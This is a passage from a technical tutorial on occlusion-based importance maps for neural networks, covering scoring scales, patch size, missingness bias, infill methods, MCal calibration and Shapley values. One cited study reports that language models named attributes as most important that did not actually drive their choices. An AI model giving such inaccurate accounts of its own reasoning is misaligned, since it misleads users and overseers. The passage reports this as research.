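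Masking the same kind of part throughout a test set gives broader evidence than a few pictures. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) did this for two networks that search telescope images for gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of one galaxy bends the light of another galaxy behind it into arcs or rings. They set the pixels in certain regions to zero and measured the probability of the correct class across thousands of images. Both networks were highly sensitive to the loss of light from the more distant galaxy, which is reassuring because that light distinguishes a lens from an ordinary galaxy. For one of the networks, this result is also expected because its training data contained the same type of large galaxy in both classes, with simulated light from a second galaxy added to only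 one of them. This result describes the networks' general behaviour, so explaining a single prediction still requires a map of that image.

### Probabilities, log-odds and logits

The output $f_c$ can be a probability, but it can also be a logit or the log-odds, which are

$$\ln\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$$

The choice between probability and log-odds matters most when the network is very confident. If masking a part lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the occlusion score measured in probability is only 0.009. But the combined probability of all other classes rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, and the log-odds fall by about 2.3, from 6.9 to 4.6. If masking a part of another image lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.50, the fall in probability is much larger, at 0.10, but the fall in log-odds is smaller, at 0.41. Which part matters more therefore depends on the scale.

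Within a single image, probability and log-odds always rank the parts in the same order, because every comparison starts from the same full image and the log-odds rise whenever the probability does. But the maps can look very different. If the full image has a probability of 0.999 and masking three parts in turn lowers it to 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50, the scores are as follows:

| Probability after masking | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds |
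|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.099 | 4.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.499 | 6.9 |

If the largest score gets the strongest colour, the first part would be almost invisible on a probability map, at 2% of full intensity, but would have 33% on a log-odds map. Probabilities are more useful for judging whether losing a part could change a decision, while log-odds are more useful for comparing amounts of evidence. However, log-odds can make trivial changes look important, since a fall in probability from 0.999999 to 0.99999 also lowers the log-odds by 2.3.

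Using logits can even change the ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines the occlusion score with the logit of the chosen class, which doesn't take the other classes into account. If masking a part lowers every logit by 2, the part gets a score of 2 for every class, although none of the probabilities have changed. In the dog and sheep example, the grass could have a logit score of 0 for "dog" but a probability score of −0.03. So a logit score shows how much a part adds to one class's own score, but not why the network preferred that class to another. A map is hard to interpret if you don't know which output was used to compute it.

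### Patch size and cost

Selvaraju and colleagues compared patches from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels on an image of a cat and a dog, using the class "tiger cat". They preferred 35×35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. They judged this by eye on one image, so 35×35 isn't a general rule, but the reasons for a compromise apply more widely.

A 10×10 patch covers 0.2% of a 224×224-pixel image, a common input size. It may hide so little of an object that the output barely changes, even if the object as a whole is essential. A 90×90 patch covers 16% and may hide the face, the ear and some background together, so the score can't show which of them mattered. Large patches also make important regions look bigger than they are. If a face is 40 pixels wide, a 90-pixel patch overlaps it at positions spread over about 130 pixels, compared with about 50 for a 10-pixel patch.

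The best mask size depends on the size of the features that the network uses, which the user usually doesn't know in advance. Trying several sizes can help, because a region that scores high at only one size calls for more caution than one that scores high at all of them.

Occlusion maps are coarser than those of many other methods. Samek and colleagues used 32×32 patches and found that the maps showed relevant regions but not the precise features within them. They also used the average compressed file size of the maps as a rough measure of how easily a person can take them in. For VGG-16, this was about 700 bytes for occlusion and 5,800 for integrated gradients, which gives every pixel its own score. A smaller file suggests a simpler map, but file size doesn't measure whether the map is faithful.

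The main cost of occlusion is that each position of the patch requires its own forward pass. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and a step of 8, the number of positions is

$$\left(\frac{224-32}{8}+1\right)^2 = 25^2 = 625$$

One more pass for the full image brings the total to 626. Halving the step to 4 roughly quadruples the number of positions, to 2,401, and a step of one pixel requires 37,249. A smaller step gives more closely spaced scores, but it can't fully make up for a large patch, because each score still measures the effect of masking the whole patch.

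With a step of 16, which needs only 169 positions, Samek and colleagues produced 2.4 occlusion maps per second for VGG-16. At the same speed per pass, a map would take about 1.5 seconds with a step of 8 and about a minute and a half with a step of 1. A step of 8 is fast enough for examining a single image, but a million images would take more than two weeks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, produced 204 maps per second in the same test, but it is harder to implement and requires access to the network's layers.

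### Words and table columns

For text, the parts are usually words. Harbecke describes two simple ways to mask a word, deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder for an unknown word. Many language models split a long word into several pieces, so the user has to mask all the pieces together to get a score for the whole word.

For example, a classifier might give the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a probability of 0.85 for "positive review". If the probability falls to 0.30 without "superb" and rises to 0.93 without "thin", then "superb" scores 0.55 and "thin" scores −0.08. Scoring all nine words takes ten passes, one for the full sentence and one for each deletion. But deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and Harbecke warns that a model may react to the bad grammar as well as to the missing information.

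In a table, the parts are columns. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and 18 other columns. To score blood pressure, the user replaces the patient's value with a neutral one, such as the average in the training data, and leaves the other columns unchanged. If the estimated risk falls from 0.70 to 0.45, the score is 0.25. Scoring all 20 columns takes 21 passes through the model, one with the original values and one for each masked column. The user doesn't have to choose a patch size, but some columns should be masked together. If three yes-or-no columns record whether someone smokes, used to smoke or never smoked, changing only one of them could produce a patient who both smokes and has never smoked.

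Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used occlusion to study how language models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. They wanted to know whether the attribute that a model named as most important had driven its choice. For comparison, they fitted a simple statistical model to earlier choices and used it to estimate which attribute had contributed most to each new one. They then masked attributes, either by removing one from the prompt or by setting it to "medium" for both options.

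In 314 cases, the language model named a different attribute from the one identified by the statistical estimate. Removing the estimated attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. Setting the attributes to "medium" instead gave similar figures, 59.6% and 30.6%. So when the two disagreed, the model's explanation was usually a worse guide to what its choice depended on than a statistical summary of its past behaviour.

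Freedman and Toni counted changed choices, not changes in probability. This measure works when a user can see only the model's answer, but it is cruder. If masking an attribute lowered the probability of the chosen option from 0.95 to 0.55, the choice would usually stay the same, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 might change it. Some choices may have changed by chance, since the models didn't always choose the same option when the researchers repeated a problem or reordered its attributes. But chance should affect both kinds of attribute about equally, so it is unlikely to explain the large difference between them.

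### Finite and infinitesimal changes

Many other importance maps use the gradient, $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$, which measures how quickly the output changes when one input value changes by an infinitesimal amount. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every pixel, so this takes much less computation than occlusion. But an infinitesimal change can affect the output very differently from removing part of the input.

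Suppose a classifier has a single input feature $x$ and gives a class the probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10x-3)}}$$

At $x = 1$, the probability is 0.999 and the gradient is only 0.009, because the curve is almost flat there. Reducing $x$ to 0 lowers the probability to 0.047, so the occlusion score is 0.95, whereas extrapolating from the gradient would give a drop of only 0.009. A gradient map would therefore make the feature look unimportant, although the prediction depends on it entirely. Using the logit $10x-3$ solves the problem here, since its gradient and occlusion score are both 10. But units inside a network can level off too, so logits can have the same problem.

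In a picture of a handwritten digit, a black background pixel may have a large gradient because brightening it would make the digit look like a different one. If the mask is black, applying it to that pixel leaves the image unchanged, so the pixel's occlusion score is 0. Occlusion is better than the gradient for measuring how much the existing content contributes to the prediction, but worse for identifying which small changes would affect the output.

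Gradients can also be noisy in deep networks. Samek and colleagues ran successive video frames of a weightlifter through VGG-16 and found that the gradient of the output for "barbell" changed much faster than the output itself. An explanation based on that gradient would also be noisy. Occlusion should be less affected because it compares two outputs instead of using the slope at a single point.

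For text, Harbecke has a more basic objection to gradients. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a very small change to those numbers gives a list that matches no word. The gradient therefore describes the model's response to inputs it can never receive. Harbecke accepts that the gradient may still be informative if the model behaves smoothly between words, but argues that users would have to check this first. Replacing one word with another produces an input the model could receive.

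Selvaraju and colleagues tested how closely faster methods agree with occlusion. Their method, Grad-CAM, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and combines them into one coarse map. They describe its maps for the picture of the cat and the dog as very similar to the occlusion maps. Over 2,510 photographs, however, the average rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion was only 0.254. This is weak agreement, though the three existing methods they tested scored lower, between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM may be a reasonable choice when occlusion would take too long, but its maps can't simply replace occlusion maps.

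## What should replace a masked part of the input?

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a user has to replace a dog's face with something else to remove it from an image. The occlusion score, which measures the resulting change in the output, therefore combines the effect of losing the face with the network's response to the replacement.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer (a transformer adapted to images) that they trained to classify brain scans. The model correctly predicted "tumor" for one scan, but when they blacked out irrelevant regions, it predicted "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Anyone who calculated importance from this masked scan would conclude that the irrelevant regions contained strong evidence of a tumour.

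The damage to an importance map depends on whether the network's response to the mask itself varies across the image. Suppose any black patch lowers the log-odds of "tumor" by 3, and hiding the tumour lowers them by another 3. The tumour then scores 6 and every other region 3. The ranking is correct, but healthy tissue looks half as important as the tumour. Now suppose the patch has this effect only on brain tissue, because the background of the scan is already black. The background scores 0 and healthy tissue 3, so the map separates the brain from the background. It would look as if the network used anatomy sensibly, although the mask alone causes this separation.

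### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by the act of masking. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class with and without masks. If $r_k$ is the share of clean inputs that the classifier assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share after random masking, the bias is the KL divergence between the two sets of shares:

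$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,r) = \sum_{k} q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{r_k}$$

For example, if a classifier labels half of the clean scans "healthy" but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.19$. The bias is 0 if masking doesn't change the share of scans given each label.

This measure misses changes that cancel out. If predictions were split evenly between "tumor" and "healthy" and masking flipped 30% of each, the split would stay even and the bias would be 0. The measure can also be positive for a network that handles masks perfectly. For example, a network might predict "tumor" exactly when a tumour is visible. If half of the scans contain a tumour and the masks hide 40% of those tumours, the share of "tumor" predictions falls from 50% to 30%. The bias is then 0.08, although the network has only responded to lost information. Sridhar and colleagues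 partly address this problem by showing that their classifier still shifted towards "healthy" when they left unmasked the central patches, which are the most likely to contain the tumour.

The term comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). Sridhar and colleagues also credit that paper with the measure, but Jain and colleagues compared the class frequencies and their entropy and did not use a KL divergence. Jain and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16×16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. With half of the squares black, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph with scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. It classified one picture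 of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

Predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions mostly had little connection with the original ones. A basic occlusion map covers far less of the image at a time, since one 16×16 square is only 0.5% of a 224×224 image. Blacking out one square probably changes the prediction much less, but it also hides much less evidence, so the distortion from the black fill could still affect how the squares are ranked.

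The problem should be worse for methods that mask many parts at once, such as LIME, which masks random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the outputs to score each part. Because these methods rely on odd inputs, someone can also manipulate their explanations by building a model that behaves differently on masked inputs to hide what it normally depends on.

### Fixed values and blur

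Replacing the masked part with a fixed colour takes the least computation, because it needs only one forward pass per mask. Black is popular partly because a zero contributes nothing in a simple linear model. Jain and colleagues point out that this doesn't justify black in a network that adds constants to its weighted sums, or when only part of the input is zero. They tried the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely resembled those for black.

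Although no colour removed the bias, the choice of colour strongly affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked parts for all 28 pairs of colours. Explanations made with different colours agreed hardly more than random ones would. A user who saw only the map made with black might therefore have drawn quite different conclusions from a user who saw only the map made with green.

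Sridhar and colleagues found that switching from black to the average colour lowered the missingness bias on chest X-rays from 0.170 to 0.097 but raised it on microscope images of breast tissue from 0.187 to 0.420. A colour that works well on one dataset may therefore work badly on another.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that the shape of a mask can itself give the classifier information. For example, masking a bird along its exact outline leaves a bird-shaped patch, which may still be evidence for "bird" in any colour. A square mask avoids this problem but adds straight edges.

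A blurred region contrasts less with its surroundings than one filled with a fixed colour. Jain and colleagues found less bias in ResNet-50 with a strong blur than with a fixed colour, though some remained. But blur leaves some of the evidence in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of an image after blurring all of it, so a low score may mean that the network can too. Blur mainly removes fine detail, so the map is best read as showing where the network depends on that detail.

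### Averaging over plausible content

Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, replace a region with several samples of what might plausibly have been there and average the results. A later version of their paper calls the method prediction difference analysis. It builds on the 2008 work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who defined the probability of class $c$ with part $i$ unknown as

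$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{x_i} p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, x_i)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the input. The sum averages the classifier's output over all possible contents $x_i of the missing part, weighting each by its probability given the rest. The score is the log-odds (base 2) of the class for the original input minus the log-odds for this average.

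Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko simplified the formula by ignoring the rest of the input and using $p(x_i)$, how often each value occurs overall. For images, this amounts to replacing the masked patch with patches from the same position in other photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues object that a pixel depends strongly on its neighbours, so a red pixel is very unlikely in the middle of a clear blue sky. They therefore place each 10×10 patch inside a 14×14 patch and sample the inner pixels from a multivariate Gaussian, given the pixels around them. They fitted the Gaussian to about 25,000 ImageNet patches.

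The maps from this conditional sampling were generally sharper than those made with patches from other photographs, but the comparison was visual, and a sharp map isn't necessarily faithful. Among the unexpected features was GoogLeNet's map for a picture of a tabby cat, where the ear was strong evidence for "tabby cat" and much of the face was evidence against it, perhaps because the face looked more like that of another kind of cat. A Gaussian distribution fitted to small patches can't produce complex content such as an eye, so the replacements are probably smooth continuations of their surroundings.

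The method is slow. Moving a 10×10 patch one pixel at a time over a 224×224 image gives $215^2 = 46{,}225$ positions, and 20 samples at each require 924,500 forward passes. Zintgraf and colleagues needed half an hour per image for AlexNet, an hour for GoogLeNet and five hours for VGG. Current hardware is faster, but one map would still take almost 40 minutes at the speed Samek and colleagues reached with VGG-16.

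### Replacements that restore the evidence

Modern generative models can produce much more realistic replacements. For text, Harbecke proposes OLM, which combines occlusion with a language model that suggests likely words for the gap. This keeps the sentence closer to normal language than simply deleting the word would. For images, Sridhar and colleagues cite methods that fill in the masked region with a generative model, but warn that these methods are often complex and can add artefacts of their own.

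Realism also changes what the score measures. In the earlier example "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", deleting "superb" lowered the probability of "positive review" from 0.85 to 0.30, a score of 0.55. A language model can infer from "but" that the missing word is probably favourable. Suppose it gives these replacements:

| Replacement | Probability from the language model | Classifier's output for "positive" |
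|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| excellent | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is $0.40 + 0.258 + 0.02 = 0.68$, so "superb" now scores only 0.17. The classifier hasn't changed and may depend on a favourable word in that position as much as before, but the score is low because the language model usually puts such a word back. Similarly, if someone masks the wheel of a car, an image generator will probably draw another wheel because the bodywork is still visible. The score could then be close to zero even for a classifier that recognises cars only by their wheels.

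Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that a part must be both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings to get a high score, and they consider predictable pixels redundant. This scoring is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a part adds to the rest of the image, but misleading for someone who wants to know which pixels the network uses.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes marginal values, which replace the missing features without regard to those that remain, from conditional values, which take the remaining features into account. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. Suppose the output is $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If both equal 2, the marginal replacement for $x_1$ averages 0, so $x_1$ scores 2 whatever the correlation. The conditional replacement averages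 $2\rho$, so the score is $2 - 2\rho$. This falls from 2 with no correlation to 0.2 with a correlation of 0.9 and 0 if the features are identical, although the output depends only on $x_1$ in all three cases.

Marginal replacement gives the better answer about the network here, but with highly correlated features it does so by creating inputs that almost never occur, such as $x_1 = 0$ with $x_2 = 2$. A real network might respond to them unpredictably. Better infill can't remove this conflict, because a replacement that always fits its surroundings can't show what happens when the evidence contradicts them or is absent. As a precaution, one can make one map with a neutral colour and another with infill. If a region scores high only with the neutral colour, it may be predictable from its surroundings, or the network may be responding to the mask. Looking at the infilled images can help to tell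 which.

### Changing how the network handles gaps

Another approach is to train the classifier on masked inputs, so that masked test inputs resemble its training data. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out at random. Under masking, this network kept its original predictions much better than the standard network did. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

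Training on masked inputs works well if the developer intends to use the new network anyway. Otherwise, the map explains the new network rather than the original. A network that often had to recognise dogs from images with their faces masked may have learned to use their ears and legs, so its map can correctly differ from the original's. The training also isn't always effective. Sridhar and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the bias for medical images and tables, but not for a language model that answered medical exam questions.

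A vision transformer can process an image with part of it left out, without replacing the missing part. It first divides the image into squares, usually 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's content and position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so users can delete the tokens for the masked region and run the network on the rest. The explanation then can't depend on the choice of a replacement value, because none is used.

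When Jain and colleagues did this with a vision transformer about as large as ResNet-50, the class frequencies stayed roughly even, and most predictions did not change when large parts of the image were removed. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. They also removed people from 21,634 photographs that contained other objects. The transformer's predictions about those objects changed less than ResNet-50's did when the people were blacked out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of transformers classifying images correctly after tokens were deleted, while ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions.

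Part of this advantage comes from the architecture. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the transformer had much less bias than ResNet-50 even with black squares, and deleting the tokens reduced the bias further. But the brain-scan classifier that changed its prediction to "healthy" was also a vision transformer, with its input masked by black patches. When Sridhar and colleagues instead made their transformers ignore the masked patches, the bias fell only slightly on chest X-rays and breast tissue, but rose on brain scans. They note that nobody knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the architecture. An incomplete set of tokens may also be unfamiliar to a transformer that has only processed complete images.

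Deleting tokens has practical limits too, because the user needs access to the inside of the network and the mask has to follow the token grid. A 32×32 patch aligned with the grid covers four tokens. If the patch moves by 8 pixels in both directions, it touches nine, and deleting all of them removes more than twice the intended area. For convolutional networks, which have no tokens to delete, Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which suppresses the masked region in the network's layers as well as in the input.

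### Correcting the logits with MCal

Retraining and changes to the architecture are impossible if a user can't modify the network. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which needs only the logits. For each masked input, it replaces the logits $\mathbf{z}$ with

$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{A}$ is a matrix and $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of constants, one per class. If masking always lowers the logit for "tumor" by 3, for example, setting the constant for that class to 3 cancels the effect. The matrix allows corrections that depend on the logits themselves. The brain-scan classifier has four classes, three kinds of tumour and no tumour, so MCal has to fit only $4^2 + 4 = 20$ numbers.

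To fit them, the user takes $n$ clean inputs and masks each one at random. If $\mathbf{z}'_i$ are the logits for masked input $i$ and $c_i$ is the class that the network predicted for its clean version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{A},\mathbf{b}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big[\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{z}'_i+\mathbf{b})\big]_{c_i}$$

The loss is small if the corrected network gives a high probability to the class it predicted before masking, whether or not that class is correct.

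Sridhar and colleagues prove that this loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one and standard gradient descent won't get stuck in a poor solution. The loss is convex because the logarithmic loss is a convex function of the corrected logits, which are linear in $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The guarantee covers only the loss on the fitting data, not the missingness bias. That bias depends only on the top class for each input, so it changes in jumps and gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

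Fitting took at most five seconds in a test with datasets of different sizes. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing. They warn that the correction may overfit when there are many classes, since a thousand classes would require about a million parameters. For such cases, they suggest a simpler version that rescales and shifts each logit separately.

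They tested MCal on eight medical datasets. The models were a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for tables of patient data. The table gives the missingness bias, averaged over masking rates. "Other replacement" means using the average colour for masked parts of images, deleting masked words from text, and using column averages for masked values in tables. "Built-in support" means the transformers ignored the masked parts or XGBoost used its own treatment of missing values.

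| Dataset | Unmodified | Other replacement | Retrained | Built-in support | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
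| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal monitoring (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets. For a classifier with two equally common classes, a bias of 0.170 would mean that masking shifted the predictions from 50/50 to about 78/22, while a bias of 0.0088 would mean a shift to about 57/43. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial fault in the outputs rather than a deep one in what the network has learned.

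The comparison with retraining favours MCal, however, because MCal had a separate correction for each masking rate, while one retrained model had to handle them all. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction typically does worse than retraining, though it sometimes did better in longer training runs on tabular data. Small differences in the results table also call for some caution, because the description gives column averages as the replacement for both the unmodified XGBoost models and the "other replacement", yet their results differ by up to 0.04.

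A more serious concern is that MCal aims to reproduce the clean prediction even if the mask hid the only evidence for it. The earlier imaginary network predicts "tumor" exactly when a tumour is visible. It labels 70% of the masked scans "healthy", and two sevenths of these contain a hidden tumour. To minimise its loss, MCal has to give every masked scan labelled "healthy" a probability of $2/7 = 0.29$ for "tumor". The occlusion score of a tumour therefore falls from about 1 to 0.71, although the network had no bias to correct. Like realistic infill, the correction partly restores what the mask removed, here by using how often tumours occur in the fitting data.

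This also complicates the evidence that MCal improves explanations. On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues masked everything except the parts that LIME or SHAP, a related method, had ranked highest. Confidence in the original prediction fell less after calibration. But MCal is fitted to restore the original prediction on masked inputs, so it could improve this result even if the rankings were no better.

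For a basic occlusion map, the correction may not change the ranking. Every mask covers the same share of the image, so every masked version gets the same correction. If there are two classes and MCal only adds constants to the logits, all log-odds scores shift by the same amount. In the first brain-scan example, this would correctly lower the tumour's score from 6 to 3 and healthy tissue's from 3 to 0. But if the black patch distorts the scores of brain tissue and not those of the background, a constant can't remove the false difference between them. The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ can change the ranking, but it is also applied only to the logits and doesn't take the mask's position into account.

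Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for masked inputs and prove that this directly harms explanations. Their method, ReCalX, recalibrates the model for such inputs. According to Sridhar and colleagues, ReCalX addresses confidence but not the shift from one class to another. The distinction matters for temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by the same positive number. This changes the confidence but never the top class, so it can't reduce missingness bias as Sridhar and colleagues measure it.

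MCal's scores also describe the corrected model, not the original. Sridhar and colleagues expect people to deploy the corrected model, which was about as accurate on clean inputs as the original. The explanation and the predictions would then come from the same system. If the original stays in use, the map shows how a different model responds to masks. In one example with GPT-4o-mini, calibration gave more importance to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a medically relevant symptom in a question about drug side effects. Sridhar and colleagues say that medical experts need to check this result and that faithfulness needs further testing. Experts could confirm that the symptom matters for the diagnosis, but not that the uncorrected model used it.

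## When does masking one part at a time mislead?

An occlusion map can mislead even when the replacement value removes a part's content and has no effect of its own. Each score measures how the output changes when one part is masked and all the others stay visible. If parts can substitute for one another, or work only in combination, these scores don't determine how much each part contributes.

### Redundant parts and combined parts

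Suppose an input has two parts, A and B, and the output depends only on which of them are visible. One network outputs 1 if either part is visible (a logical OR), and another outputs 1 only if both are (a logical AND).

| Visible parts | Output, OR | Output, AND |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the OR network, masking A leaves the output at 1 because B is still visible, so A scores $1 - 1 = 0$. B scores 0 for the same reason. The map is blank even though masking both parts lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the AND network, masking either part lowers the output to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, which is twice the effect of masking both.

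*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests the OR case with images that contain two patches, either of which is enough for the full output. Masking one patch at a time would give both a score of 0. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the output high, failed differently in the experiment. It usually highlighted only one of the two patches, since one is enough to keep the output high. Most of the other methods highlighted both, but some of them also highlight patches that have no effect on the output, so this result may be weak evidence that they identify the patches that matter.

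The search query "hot dog" is a simple AND case for text. A classifier might assign the full query to "food", but "dog" alone to "pets" and "hot" alone to "weather". If the probability of "food" is close to 1 for the full query and close to 0 when either word is masked, each word has an occlusion score of about 1.

Partial redundancy can also come from the scale of the output. Suppose the logit of a two-class network is $-2$ plus 5 for each visible part. The parts don't interact on this scale, and each has a logit score of 5. But the probability is 0.9997 with both parts visible, 0.953 with one and 0.119 with neither, so each part scores only 0.047 in probability, although masking both lowers it by 0.88. Using logits or log-odds solves the problem here, but not if the redundancy arises inside the network, for example because a unit responds fully to either part.

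*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) explains both failures with one formula. It divides the output into the separate effects of single parts and interaction effects, which occur only when several parts are present together. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 for a visible part and 0 for a masked one, the two networks are

$$\text{OR} = a + b - ab, \qquad \text{AND} = ab$$

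Occlusion adds the whole interaction to the score of every part involved. In the OR network, each part has a separate effect of 1, and the interaction between them is $-1$, so each part scores 0. In the AND network, the parts have no separate effects, and each scores the full interaction of 1. According to the paper, prediction difference analysis does the same, averaged over the replacement values. Realistic infill therefore doesn't remove the double counting.

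### The average over all orders

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, divides the interaction instead. To calculate it, one removes the parts one after another, records how much the output falls at each step, and repeats this for every possible order. A part's Shapley value is the average fall that its removal causes. For $M$ parts, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula

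$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are visible. Their formula adds parts instead of removing them, which gives the same average. Read as a removal, $S^R$ contains the parts that are still visible after part $i$ has gone in order $R$.

With two parts there are two orders:

| Order of removal | OR: fall for A | OR: fall for B | AND: fall for A | AND: fall for B |
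|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values now add up to 1, the effect of masking both parts. For any network, they add up to the effect of masking all the parts, because the falls in each order add up to that total. In terms of interactions, an effect that involves $|S|$ parts is divided equally among them, so each gets $1/|S|$ of it.

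But the two networks now have identical Shapley values, and so does a third network with output $0.5a + 0.5b$, which has no interaction. Changing the prediction requires masking one part in the AND network and both in the OR network, and the Shapley values don't show which network needs which. Plain occlusion scores are more informative here, provided the user also runs one pass with everything masked to get the total effect. That effect is 1 in all three networks, while the occlusion scores sum to 0 for OR, 1 for the third network and 2 for AND. This comparison is less useful with many parts, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

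When an input has two parts, the Shapley value of one part is the average of the fall in the classifier's output when only that part is masked and the rise when only that part is visible.

| Network | Fall when masked alone | Rise when shown alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $0.5a + 0.5b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first number measures whether the part is necessary, and the second measures whether it is sufficient. Reporting them separately preserves this distinction, which is lost in the average.

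Exact Shapley values also need an output for every combination of parts, $2^M$ in total. A 224×224 image divided into 32×32 patches has 49 parts and about 563 trillion combinations. At the speed Samek and colleagues reached with VGG-16, one map would take more than 40,000 years. In practice, people sample random orders in which to remove the parts. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, give the computation required as the number of samples times the number of features, and consider this too slow to be practical. For 49 patches and 100 orders, that is 4,900 passes, compared with 50 for plain occlusion. The result is still approximate. A part whose removal lowers the output by 1 in half of the 100 orders and by 0 in the rest gets a value of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05.

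The extra inputs are also more heavily masked. Plain occlusion hides 2% of this image at a time, while the Shapley calculation hides about half of it on average. Unless the replacement value is perfect, heavier masking increases the risk of missingness bias, and a Shapley value could largely reflect the network's response to the masks.

### Masking several parts together

A remedy that needs less computation is to use larger patches. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that masking single elements ignores their dependence on one another and that patches of pixels give better results than single pixels. If A and B are next to each other, one patch can cover both and will score 1 in both the OR and AND networks. This solves the blank map and the double counting, but it doesn't show how the two parts work together. It also fails if the redundant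 parts are far apart, like the front and back wheels of a car, since a patch large enough to hide both would hide most of the car.

Patch size affects the scores as well as the sharpness of the map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) warns that the number of features removed together strongly influences the result, because the networks are nonlinear. A region that scores 0 with small patches and high with large ones may contain redundant evidence.

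Pairwise masking doesn't require the parts to be neighbours. The user masks A, then B, then both, and calculates

$$I_{AB} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus A}) - f(x_{\setminus B}) + f(x_{\setminus AB})$$

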